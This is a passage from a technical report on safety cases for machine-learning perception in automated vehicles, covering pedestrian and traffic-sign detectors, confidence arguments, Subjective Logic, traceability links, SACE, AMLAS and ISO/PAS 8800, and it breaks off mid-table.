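The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one. An engineer with only this figure might try to improve the network everywhere, but one with the separate results might instead restrict the system to good light or add lamps. The order of the bright and dark sections also matters, because an aircraft that has drifted in the dark enters the bright section from a worse position.

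Developers often don't know the order of conditions in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a set of starting conditions from which every scenario has an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and which still holds at the end of each scenario if no error occurs. The error probability over $k$ scenarios in any order is then at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For any mixture of bright and dark, they found such a set with $\varepsilon = 0.306$. After five scenarios the bound is already 84%, which is too high to support a safety claim.

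All of these figures depend on the table of answers. The analysis treats the measured shares as true probabilities, with no margin for small samples. It also assumes that the network's answer depends only on the current state and the light, so it can underestimate long runs of errors, as calculations that assume independent misses do. Someone also has to list the conditions, and a taxiway in fog belongs to neither group. Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat the probabilities with caution.

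A detector at a crossing could use the same method if its developers included the number of consecutive misses in the state. They could then count how often one miss follows another instead of assuming that misses are independent. This would require a much larger table and enough labelled video to fill it.

### An argument for each item of evidence

Each result so far supports a safety claim only under certain conditions. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) propose stating these conditions in separate confidence arguments. They mark six places in the GSN graph where a reviewer should ask for one: the assumptions about the ODD and the interfaces, the performance targets, the choice of model and training process, the training data, the test data, and the results.

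For test data and results, they set out the logic with a formula. In simplified form, with $E(S)$ as the score on a test set $S$, the safety argument relies on the step

$$E(S) > \text{test target} \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{requirement met} \mid \text{assumptions hold}) > \text{required level}$$

The left side is a measurement, and the right side is a claim about the road. Inferring the claim from the measurement needs its own support, which they divide into four claims.

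Suppose a detector finds 95% of the partly hidden pedestrians in a test set, and the developers want to use this as evidence that it copes with occlusion at the crossing. The table shows how the four claims apply to this result.

| Claim | Support needed for the occlusion test |
|---|---|
| The test set can reveal the relevant faults | Images that hide legs, heads and sides of the body, in case the network relies on one of them |
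| The test set represents the real inputs | Pushchairs, railings and parked vans about as often as at real crossings |
| The score is related to performance on the road | The same camera as in the car, and a link from single frames to whole approaches |
| The result extends to inputs outside the test set | Reasons to expect similar results for obstacles that nobody listed |

To examine the first claim, Burton and colleagues trained SqueezeNet on CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset, and looked for feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten such maps were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before the lower half was covered, and for only 5% to 25% afterwards.

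The network thus has features that depend on visible legs. If the test set hides mostly heads and shoulders, the 95% could conceal a weakness in detecting pedestrians behind parked cars, which usually hide the legs first. The developers should add images of pedestrians with hidden legs and report the result separately. The experiment gives a reason to doubt the test set until somebody has checked this, but it doesn't prove that the weakness exists, because the authors chose maps that respond to legs and don't report how many of the covered pedestrians the detector then missed.

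### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Confidence arguments in words are hard to combine. Subjective Logic, a calculus by Audun Jøsang, expresses the state of the evidence in numbers. An opinion on a claim consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

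The constant $W$, usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim, sets how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. The expected probability is $b + a\,u$, where $a$ is the probability one would assume without evidence, here 0.5. The table applies this to the claim that a detector will find the next person in fog.

| Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
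| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 170 | 0.225 | 0.766 | 0.009 | 0.230 |

The last two rows have the same detection rate, but one is based on ten times as much data, which reduces its uncertainty to about a ninth of the other's. An ordinary percentage would not show this difference.

The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, not their quality. If all 220 people in the last row came from one foggy video, $u$ would still be 0.009. Subjective Logic therefore can't replace the four claims of Burton and colleagues, which must justify treating the observations as separate and relevant evidence.

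### CUBICS

The middle row comes from a real detector. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and forms one opinion for each. It then combines these into one opinion for the whole ODD, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

They first tested the method on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 rounds, the estimates had settled close to the true rates and were rightly less certain for rare situations. They then trained the detector YOLOv12-Large on BDD100K and evaluated it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images, grouped by weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one trial.

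| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The detection rate looks precise and moderate in the pooled row, but it is much lower in the fog row. Combining the separate opinions also gives 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate, because the combined opinion retains the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur.

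Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case for more testing or for restricting the ODD. Restricting the ODD seems the better first step. If the 22 people are independent trials, the true detection rate is between 10% and 44% with 95% probability, and even 44% is far below the average. If they come from two or three images, the range is much wider and the developers need more data first.

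The method depends on correct labels for weather and time. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving results from clear days into other situations. They report that such errors raise the uncertainty $u$, but their formula implies the opposite, because any added observation lowers $u$. If just 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, that dangerous situation would look safer and better known, with the expected probability rising from 25% to 51% and the uncertainty falling from 0.083 to 0.030.

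The authors list further limits. Adding more attributes would soon leave most situations with hardly any data. A distant, half-hidden person counts as much as one directly ahead of the car. Failures can cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothes at night. The combined estimate covers only situations that somebody has defined.

### When perception is no longer a separate component

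End-to-end driving networks raise a more basic objection, because if the industry moves to them, requirements on a pedestrian detector might seem obsolete. These networks turn camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands, and developers train the whole chain together. They need not output a list of pedestrians, and without that list RQ1.1 and RQ1.2 have nothing to apply to.

The objection is right about requirements on the interface, but the car must still stop for someone on the crossing, and developers can test that requirement on the car's behaviour. Salay and colleagues measure misperceptions separately, but developers lose that ability here. If the car fails to stop, it is harder to tell whether the network missed the person or planned badly, and so harder to know which data to collect.

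*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows what a safety case can look like for a driving system built on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and spoken or written instructions and produces driving actions. The example is SimLingo, which drives by camera in the CARLA simulator and can explain its actions in words.

The method starts with a hazard analysis of nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. It adds "safe events", which describe the right outcome when a passenger gives a sensible instruction, to the usual list of dangerous events. The two kinds of event provide the basis for two reusable GSN patterns. One is an argument that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and the other is an argument that it accepts adequate ones. Both are needed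 because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is left to specify, because the patterns specify behaviour without needing an internal interface. The safety case also includes a perception goal, which is that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly. But the goal doesn't define "properly" with a distance, error limit or miss rate, so it is much weaker than RQ1. The system must also register the pedestrian behind the car before it can correctly refuse to reverse.

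Much of the work is therefore left to validation. The safety case applies to a simulator in which vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and validation has to show that the results carry over to real cameras and streets. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception, uncertainty, and ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work.

Formal bounds can also cover conditions between those that anyone has driven. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) bounds the steering output of an end-to-end network under a physical disturbance such as glare, and uses the vehicle's dynamics to relate this single-frame bound to closed-loop driving. But a limit on how much glare changes the steering doesn't show that the steering was correct without glare.

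The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for these systems still consists mainly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical versions will need run-time mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner. Such a mechanism makes the planner's proposed path a new interface. For example, a separate pedestrian detector could check whether the path leads through a person, and RQ1 would then apply to that detector.

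### Checking the assumptions after release

Developers can't finish validation before the first car is sold. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) cites an estimate that validating a function such as highway driving may take 6.62 billion kilometres. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 20,000 kilometres a year would need 33 years to cover that distance. Developers therefore have to continue validation with data from the field, which is most useful when they use it to test particular assumptions.

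| Assumption | Field data that tests it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| People more than a metre from the crossing won't cross before the car arrives | Paths of pedestrians near crossings | Extend RQ1 to people walking towards the crossing |
| The car can stop within 50 metres | Measured delays and braking on wet roads and worn tyres | Lower the speed or increase the distance |
| The next component ignores a single missed frame | Changes in braking after short misses | Correct the tracker or tighten RQ1.1 |
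| The ODD description matches the streets | Journeys with conditions absent from the test data | Restrict the ODD until tests cover them |

None of these checks requires a collision. Developers can also test a new detector in shadow mode, in which it processes the camera images but does not influence the car.

Nobody labels the images on the road, so a missed pedestrian is not recorded as a miss. Reviewers can find some misses by working backwards from a later detection. If the detector first finds a person at 20 metres, the recording from 50 metres usually shows whether that person was already in view. If so, a reviewer can count the frames in between as misses. Finding people whom the detector never detects requires another source, such as lidar or a sample of recordings that people check by hand.

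Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS for such data. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain when a miss occurs, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. But it gives old and new observations equal weight. If a worn lens doubled a 5% miss rate after 10,000 detections, the estimate would rise only to about 5.5% over the next 1,000. To notice the worn lens, developers have to compare recent results with older ones instead of adding them together.

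## Assembling the argument and keeping its links intact

In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, and trace code back to its requirements. If a programmer edits a line, the team can look up which requirements depend on it and repeat their tests. Neither kind of tracing is possible in a trained network, because no group of weights corresponds to RQ1 or RQ1.1.

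Gauerhof and four colleagues at Bosch proposed a replacement in *On the Necessity of Explicit Artifact Links in Safety Assurance Cases for Machine Learning* (2021), the last article in her dissertation. They argued that developers should explicitly link their artefacts, meaning the documents, datasets, models and test results they produce while developing the network. One reason is the division of work between safety experts, who write the component's specification, and machine-learning experts, who build the network. The safety experts pass on the requirements but may not pass on the knowledge behind them.

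### Artefacts and the links between them

| Stage | Artefacts |
|---|---|
| System engineering | ODD description; system architecture |
| Requirements | Safety requirements; data requirements; specifications for data collection and labelling; semantic domain model |
| Data management | Datasets with a log of how developers split them; record of the labelling process; annotations such as weather; analysis of distributions and correlations |
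| Design and training | Record of the network's architecture and training settings; the trained network |
| Verification and validation | Test set-ups and results; reasons for the decisions that followed |

The semantic domain model extends the ODD with whatever affects the sensors and the network. It would include the contrast between pedestrians and their background, which mattered at the plaza.

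Seven links connect the stages. The table shows what an assessor can check with each.

| Link | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| 1. System engineering – requirements | Whether each requirement follows from the safety goals, the ODD and the architecture |
| 2. Requirements – data | Whether the data covers the semantic domain model and the labels are good enough |
| 3. Requirements – training | Whether design choices serve a requirement, such as dropout for robustness, or a monitor where the network can't meet the requirement alone |
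| 4. Requirements – tests | Whether each requirement has a test and a way to judge the output |
| 5. Data – training | Which version of the images and labels produced this network |
| 6. Data – tests | Whether the test images stayed out of training and include unusual inputs |
| 7. Training – tests | Whether the results belong to the network that is in the car |

Developers must be able to follow each link in both directions. They also need a configuration management system that records which versions of the artefacts belong together.

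Link 4 needs particular scrutiny. Gauerhof, Gansch and colleagues accept that early requirements may be vague, and they let developers set requirements based on what tests show the network can achieve. This is practical, but it can lower a requirement to whatever the detector happens to achieve. They add that developers must align such requirements with the other components. An assessor should therefore trace every requirement that changed after a test back along link 1 and check that the rest of the car changed too.

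### Two detectors, two chains of links

The Bosch paper illustrates the links with two published evaluations. One is a distance-based test of a pedestrian detector by Lyssenko and colleagues. Its requirement is that a correct detection matters more the closer the pedestrian is, so they needed images of people at many distances. The CARLA simulator supplied a depth map and a class for every pixel but didn't separate individual pedestrians, so they had to process its output before they could label each person's distance. They split the images at random, then checked that the training, validation and test sets had similar distributions of distance. Because the dataset was small, they also trained on random crops of the images.

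All of this work depends on the wording of one requirement. If the developers later replaced distance with time to collision, they would also need speeds, which a single image doesn't contain. With links from the requirement to the data, they would notice that the old labels no longer suffice. The links also help if the detector does badly at certain distances, because the developers can trace the problem back to the data requirement and revise it to include more people at those distances.

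The other evaluation, by Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, concerns a lidar function that classifies objects such as vehicles. They divide the area around the car into grid cells and estimate the miss rate in each. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a graph of how conditions such as weather or reflections influence the misses, and recorded data supplies its probabilities. This gives "performance limitation maps", which show the miss rate in each cell $c$ under a condition $w$. The overall miss rate in a cell is

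$$P(\text{miss} \mid c) = \sum_w P(\text{miss} \mid c, w)\,P(w \mid c)$$

Suppose the function misses 4% of vehicles in one cell on dry roads and 30% in spray, and 5% of the vehicles in that cell are in spray. The cell's overall miss rate is then 5.3%, and the problem is visible only if dry roads and spray are mapped separately. To make separate maps, the team needs recordings labelled for spray. The system records its own detections, but people have to label the triggering conditions, and they will label spray only if the semantic domain model and the labelling specification include it. If the experts suspect that a condition is missing, they add it to the domain model, and the data team labels it in the next round.

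The experts also decide whether the function is robust enough. The paper gives them no threshold, so the links record their judgement but don't show that it is right.

### Building the argument stage by stage

Linked artefacts still need an argument that explains why they support the safety claim. Two guidance documents from the University of York describe how to build this argument during development. For the learned component, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a GSN pattern, an argument template with blanks for system-specific details, and attach the evidence from that stage.

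*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system and counts 34 safety artefacts. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) present AMLAS in a journal article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. Gauerhof and her Bosch colleagues credit AMLAS with explaining how the evidence from each stage supports that stage's claims, but find little in it about links between stages.

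*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for assuring the whole system. Version 1.1, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly revises the last stage. The table applies all eight to the pedestrian crossing.

| SACE stage | Claim that the developers have to support | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The description of where and how the car operates is complete and correct | UK roads in daylight, with children and adults listed separately |
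| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The developers have identified them all | The car reaches an occupied crossing without slowing down |
| 3. Safe operating concept | If the car follows the concept, it sufficiently reduces the risk in every hazardous scenario | The car stops for people who are crossing, and drives more slowly if a long-range sensor fails |
| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements at each level capture the intent of those above | RQ1 to RQ3 for the detector |
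| 5. Design | The design makes it possible to meet the requirements | A camera, a second sensor and a run-time monitor |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The developers have found and managed the dangers that the design itself introduces | Low sun dazzles the chosen camera |
| 7. Operation out of context | The car remains safe when it leaves its operating context | The car notices that dusk is falling and stops safely |
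| 8. Verification | The evidence shows that the car meets each requirement | Tests of the detector, the braking system and the whole car |

SACE and AMLAS connect at Stage 4 of SACE, where developers break the requirements down level by level, from the car to its subsystems and components. Once they assign a requirement such as RQ1 to a learned component, they can switch to AMLAS, which takes that requirement as its input. The evidence on the detector then supports the verification argument in Stage 8 of SACE.

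The teams on either side of this connection have to exchange assumptions as well as numbers, such as the speed and delay used to derive the 50 metres in RQ1. If the detector can't meet RQ1, its team has to tell the vehicle team, which then has to change the design and redefine the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues insist that the redefined requirements remain traceable to the safe operating concept.

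SACE leaves out two things a manufacturer needs. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, and shows how hard that definition is to supply. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority. SACE also covers only the work before deployment, so developers need another method to keep the argument valid afterwards.

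### When one pose causes misses

Suppose recordings from the road show that the detector misses people who crouch on the crossing, for instance to pick up a dropped bag. The developers would have to follow this discovery through the whole chain.

1. They add crouching to the poses in the ODD description and the semantic domain model, which so far list only standing, walking and running.
2. They check whether the camera allows the detector to meet RQ1. A crouching adult 90 cm tall is only 25 pixels tall at 50 metres, and reaches the 47 pixels of a standing adult at 26 metres. From 60 km/h, a car that brakes instantly at 5.6 m/s² needs 25 of those metres to stop.
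3. They refine RQ10, which asks for a sufficient range of pedestrians, to require a minimum number of crouching people at each distance.
4. They count the crouching people in the dataset, record more, and keep each person's images on one side of the split between training and test data.
5. They retrain the network. All earlier test results now belong to the old weights. A monitor such as FACER, which uses the detector's internal features, needs retraining too.
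6. They test the new network on crouching people and repeat the old tests. To support a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, they need about 300 independent crouching people without a miss.
7. They update the argument, and ask why the pose was missing in the first place. Whoever forgot crouching may also have forgotten people who have fallen over.

The second step could make the later ones pointless, because new recordings won't help if 25 pixels are too few for any network.

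ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, divide such maintenance into two phases, as Cârlan explains. The team first analyses what a change affects and then updates the safety case. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that partly automates the analysis for arguments that the data is sufficient. The method starts from a change in the inputs that the component has to handle and traces the effects on other artefacts, such as datasets and performance requirements, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It then gives safety engineers recommendations. Cârlan and colleagues built it into FASTEN, a model-based engineering environment, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector.

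For the crouching pedestrians, the qualitative part of such an analysis would identify the datasets and requirements that depend on pose. The quantitative part could then compare the number of crouching people required with the number present. If the test set required 300 and contained 40, it would be sensible to recommend recording 260 more. The engineers would still have to judge whether 300 is the right number.

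*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) describes a related method, using a camera-based emergency braking system as its example. Developers tag the parts of the safety argument and express each piece of evidence as a metric or a logical formula. After a change, they can run a query to find evidence that is no longer valid. With the tag "pose" and the condition "at least 300 crouching people", the query would immediately reveal the gap. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes formal methods for linking the ODD and the data, the link in which the pose was lost.

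But a query can follow only the connections someone has recorded. If nobody recorded that the monitor depends on the detector's weights, the query won't flag the monitor after retraining, and the monitor may keep evaluating the new network using the old one's features.

### Requirements debt

Teams don't always get through such a list before the next change. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied what happens when they don't in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They define requirements debt as a build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that hinders later development. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers for about an hour each. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect), and the analysis covered more than 800 passages.

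They identified several ways in which the debt builds up:

- Semantic drift: after updates, the written requirements no longer describe what the system has learnt to do.
- Validation backlog: new software arrives faster than the team can verify it.
- Calibration debt: engineers install a better sensor but postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensors.
- Safety assurance lag: the hazard analysis and the evidence fall behind the system and the current methods.
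- Traceability debt: a change reaches some artefacts but not the others that depend on it.

In most of these cases, a link that was once correct has gone out of date. An outdated link is harder to notice than a missing one because the documents still refer to each other.

One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement is that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This rule is reasonable for a product but risky for a safety case. If an update finds more adults but fewer children, the team has to check the result for children against the requirement for children, regardless of the gain for adults.

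Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt mainly to the difference in speed between AI development and requirements work, and less to negligence. They recommend debt registers that list pending re-validations and compliance gaps. Such a register would show that the tests on crouching people are still outstanding, but someone also needs the authority to stop a release because of missing tests.

The study's evidence consists of interviews, in which people described changing requirements, late validation and gaps in documentation. The researchers connected these accounts to the concept of debt. They didn't measure how common the debt is or how often it leads to a missed pedestrian, and they don't claim that the results generalise statistically.

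### An argument that grows with the car

Unfinished work builds up easily if a team writes the safety argument only at the end. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) consider this habit widespread in the car industry. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, they propose a life cycle in which the argument and the vehicle develop together. They first derived six requirements for such a process, three from the literature and three from expert judgement. For instance, the process must show how the argument matures through revisions and how developers monitor and update it after deployment.

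The resulting life cycle has three phases. In baselining, the developers choose a general framework of GSN patterns. During evolution, they adapt it to their vehicle by filling in blanks, removing parts that don't apply and adding missing ones. Continuous maintenance begins with deployment and relies on safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim.

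Loba and colleagues illustrate this with automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs and must not operate in heavy snowfall. One claim is that the truck correctly detects snowfall, and a suitable indicator is how often it fails to. If the failure rate crosses the threshold, the developers look for the cause. They can then recalibrate the threshold or the assumptions behind it, change the argument (and often the truck), or correct the general framework so that later projects benefit.

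The example also contains a flaw of the last kind. The framework included claims that the truck recognises when it leaves its ODD, but no claim that it then carries out a safe stop. This claim was added, and its absence was treated as a defect in the framework.

Recalibration takes the least effort of the three responses and is the easiest to abuse. If the indicator for missed crouching pedestrians crosses its limit, raising the limit ends the alarm but leaves those pedestrians in the same danger. Loba and colleagues require a root-cause analysis before any response, but they don't give a rule for when recalibration is acceptable. They also demonstrate the life cycle only on this small example, so it is still unclear how much work it would take for a complete vehicle.

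### Complete links and insufficient evidence

A sceptical assessor might object that a complete set of links shows good record-keeping rather than safety. The crossing study partly supports this objection. RQ1 can be correctly linked to a test, the test to a dataset and the dataset to a trained network, even though the test left out anyone as small in the image as an adult 50 metres away. An assessor who checked only the links would not notice this omission.

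The York authors make the same point about requirements at different levels. Developers have to explain why the relationship between them is sufficient, not just state that it exists. They suggest "rich traceability", in which each link includes its own justification. The link from RQ1 to its test would then need a sentence such as "people 50 metres away are more than 50 pixels tall in this camera", which a reviewer could refute with one calculation. SACE also has a separate stage for hazardous failures, because meeting every identified requirement doesn't rule them out.

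Loba and colleagues add that accumulating evidence doesn't produce a valid argument. Developers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around what they already have. They cite the official review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft destroyed by fire, as an example of where this bias can lead.

The objection goes too far if it treats the links as mere paperwork, because a broken link can undermine a claim even though an intact one doesn't prove it. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset contains 1,500 unannotated images, and a traceability check finds them before they can degrade the trained network. An excellent test result is also no evidence about the car if it belongs to an earlier set of weights than the one in the car, and without link 7 nobody can tell whether it does.

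An assessor with limited time should start with the links where a requirement changes units, such as from metres to pixels or from single frames to a whole approach. In the crossing study, the 50-pixel cut-off and the ambiguous "1 in 5 frames" both occur at such links.

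## A complete example: traffic signs under ISO/PAS 8800

Stop signs should be an easier case than pedestrians, because regulations define what they look like. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic-sign detector from the vehicle's needs to the test results. BSI, the UK's national standards body, published it. Richard Hawkins also co-wrote the pedestrian-crossing study and AMLAS, and the use case has much the same structure.

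The detector receives camera images that another component has cleaned up and resized. It draws a box around each object and assigns the box a class. An object database combines these results with data from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the car.

ISO/PAS 8800 divides the development of such a component into phases and requires specific documents, data and results from each. The table shows how they fit together. The claims follow the argument patterns of AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues apply to the same example in their 2025 article.

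| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated requirements | Vehicle safety analysis, ODD, camera data format | SR1 to SR3 | The detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| ML requirements | SR1 to SR3, ODD | MLR1 and MLR2 | MLR1 and MLR2 capture the intent of SR1 to SR3 |
| Data | MLR1 and MLR2 | DR1 to DR5, three datasets | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the network |
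| Design and training | Development data, internal test data | One selected network, a log of decisions | The way the developers built the network is sufficient |
| Verification | Selected network, separate verification data | Test results | The network meets MLR1 and MLR2 on new images |

Hawkins doesn't test these links with numbers. The counterexamples and calculations used to test them here are this report's additions to the use case.

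### Three safety requirements

The vehicle analysis starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs the car will pass, the frame rate, the number of detections that the decision component needs, and the stopping distance. They arrive at three requirements:

- **SR1:** detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
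- **SR2:** don't report stop signs that aren't there, within a limit discussed below.
- **SR3:** place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins doesn't give the numbers behind the 95% and the 80 metres, so a reader can't recalculate either. With a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking, 80 metres is enough for a gentle stop at 2.0 m/s² from about 55 km/h, or a firm one at 5.6 m/s² from about 80 km/h. The safety argument has to state which of these stops it assumes.

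SR1 has the same weakness as the "1 in 5 frames" figure for pedestrians, because it doesn't limit how the misses are distributed. At 54 km/h and 30 images a second, the car records 160 images over the last 80 metres. A 95% detection rate allows eight misses in those images, which would do no harm if they were scattered. But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the 20th also reaches 95%, and the car may then drive past one stop sign in 20 without slowing down.

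Abbaspour and colleagues suggest comparing measured performance with a risk target, for example one undesired event per million kilometres. If the car meets a stop sign every 10 kilometres and each completely missed sign counts as an undesired event, the car may miss 1 sign in 100,000, but SR1 allows 5,000 times as many misses.

To repair SR1, engineers could set the limit per sign instead of per frame. The detector would then have to report all but a stated share of signs often enough before the last point at which the car can brake. A limit on consecutive misses would also help. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues set one for their lane detector. Their tracker may extrapolate lane markings for at most 0.94 seconds, so the detector must not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection. But a limit per sign needs far more evidence. To support a limit of 1 missed sign in 1,000 with 95% confidence,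 testers need to run the detector on about 3,000 different stop signs without a complete miss.

SR2 is ambiguous. It says that where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This can mean that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. It can also mean that the detector must not report a sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow a false report at 98% confidence in every frame. The AMLAS article resolves the ambiguity by requiring a probability of false detection below 1% in each frame.

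Even with the clearer wording, a detector just within the limit could report a non-existent stop sign about once every three seconds at 30 images a second. The decision component can filter out isolated reports, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause a false report in every image until the car passes it. SR2 therefore also needs a limit on how long a false detection may last, or on the number of unnecessary stops per hour.

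### One score for three requirements

Developers can't train a network directly on SR1 to SR3, so Hawkins translates them into two machine-learning requirements. MLR1 requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. MLR2 requires the same score under a list of difficult conditions. Hawkins chose mAP because it combines missed signs, false detections and box placement, which correspond to the three safety requirements.

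A detector can meet MLR1 and still violate SR1. Suppose it finds 90% of the stop signs in the test images without a single false detection, and never finds the other 10%. Its precision $p$ is then 1 up to a recall $r$ of 0.9 and counts as 0 beyond it:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^{0.9} 1\,dr + \int_{0.9}^{1} 0\,dr = 0.90$$

This passes MLR1, but SR1 requires 95%. Raising MLR1's limit to 0.95 would guarantee only that the detector finds 95% of the signs at some confidence threshold. The car may use a different threshold, and the detector may produce too many false detections at the threshold that reaches 95%.

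The link to SR2 is weak because precision depends on the share of test frames that contain a stop sign. A detector that finds 95% of stop signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other frames has a precision of 99% if half of the test frames contain a stop sign. If only 1 frame in 200 contains one, which is closer to real driving, the same detector's precision falls to 32%.

SR3 sets a limit in metres, whereas mAP depends on each box's intersection over union (IoU) with the label. Through the camera in the pedestrian study, a stop sign 75 cm wide would be about 13 pixels wide at 80 metres, and a sideways error of 1.2 metres would be 21 pixels. A box could therefore lie entirely beside the sign, with an IoU of 0, and still meet SR3. A box can also fail SR3 despite a high IoU. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, a box 10% too wide and 10% too high places the sign at 73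 metres instead of 80. That is six times the permitted error, but the IoU is still 0.83, which is above the threshold in most evaluations.

Hawkins recognises that the 0.90 needs a justification, and asks developers to calculate distances from the images and show that an IoU that violates the mAP limit also violates SR3. The safety argument needs the converse, that every box that violates SR3 also fails the IoU test, because a good mAP supports SR3 only if that is true. The two examples show that neither direction holds in general.

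The simplest repair is to drop the combined score and set separate limits on missed signs, false detections per frame and position error in metres, all at the confidence threshold that the car will use. Shahbeigi and colleagues moved in this direction by setting separate limits on recall and precision. They also limit the mean squared position error to 0.66 metres, but a squared error has the unit m², and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres.

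Developers could then validate the limits by simulation, as Paterson and colleagues suggest in the AMLAS article. They would simulate a car whose detector only just meets the machine-learning requirements and check whether it stops. They should try different patterns of error with the same score, including one in which the detector never finds certain signs.

### German images for UK roads

The next stage turns MLR1 and MLR2 into five data requirements. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic signs, all from German roads, although the car will drive in the UK.

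| Requirement | What the developers do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's camera | Use a comparable camera with the same resolution | Whether the camera's position on the car matches |
| DR2: all signs exist on UK roads | Remove signs that the UK doesn't use | UK signs that are missing from the German data |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check random samples | How much too large a box may be |
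| DR4: equal number of images for every UK sign | Merge rare wildlife signs into one class and leave out surplus speed-limit images | Signs without images, and merged signs without a class of their own |
| DR5: images for each viable combination of conditions | Count images by condition and add synthetic ones | Which combinations are viable |

Removing German signs satisfies DR2 but doesn't supply the UK signs that DR4 requires. The lack of UK signs may not matter for detecting stop signs, but the use case describes a detector for all the signs in the ODD.

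Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but its size, origin and number of classes match those of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe this public dataset of 51,840 images. They recorded about 10 hours of daytime video and kept 30 images of each physical sign, so the images show 1,728 signs, about 40 per class.

If Hawkins's example does use GTSRB, it has a more basic problem. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the dataset, each image is a cropped picture of one sign with a narrow border. Such pictures can train a network to tell signs apart, but not to find them in a street scene. Developers also can't use them to measure how often the detector reports a stop sign where there is no sign. The institute's companion dataset, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013),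 has full street scenes, but only 900 of them.

The developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. If they chose these images at random from GTSRB, all but about 2 of the 1,728 physical signs would appear in both the training and the test data. GTSRB's own split avoids this by keeping all images of a sign together. The fix is to split the data the same way and, for this car, to record signs on UK roads.

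### What is a viable combination?

MLR2 and DR5 both refer to a list of six conditions:

| Condition | Values | Number |
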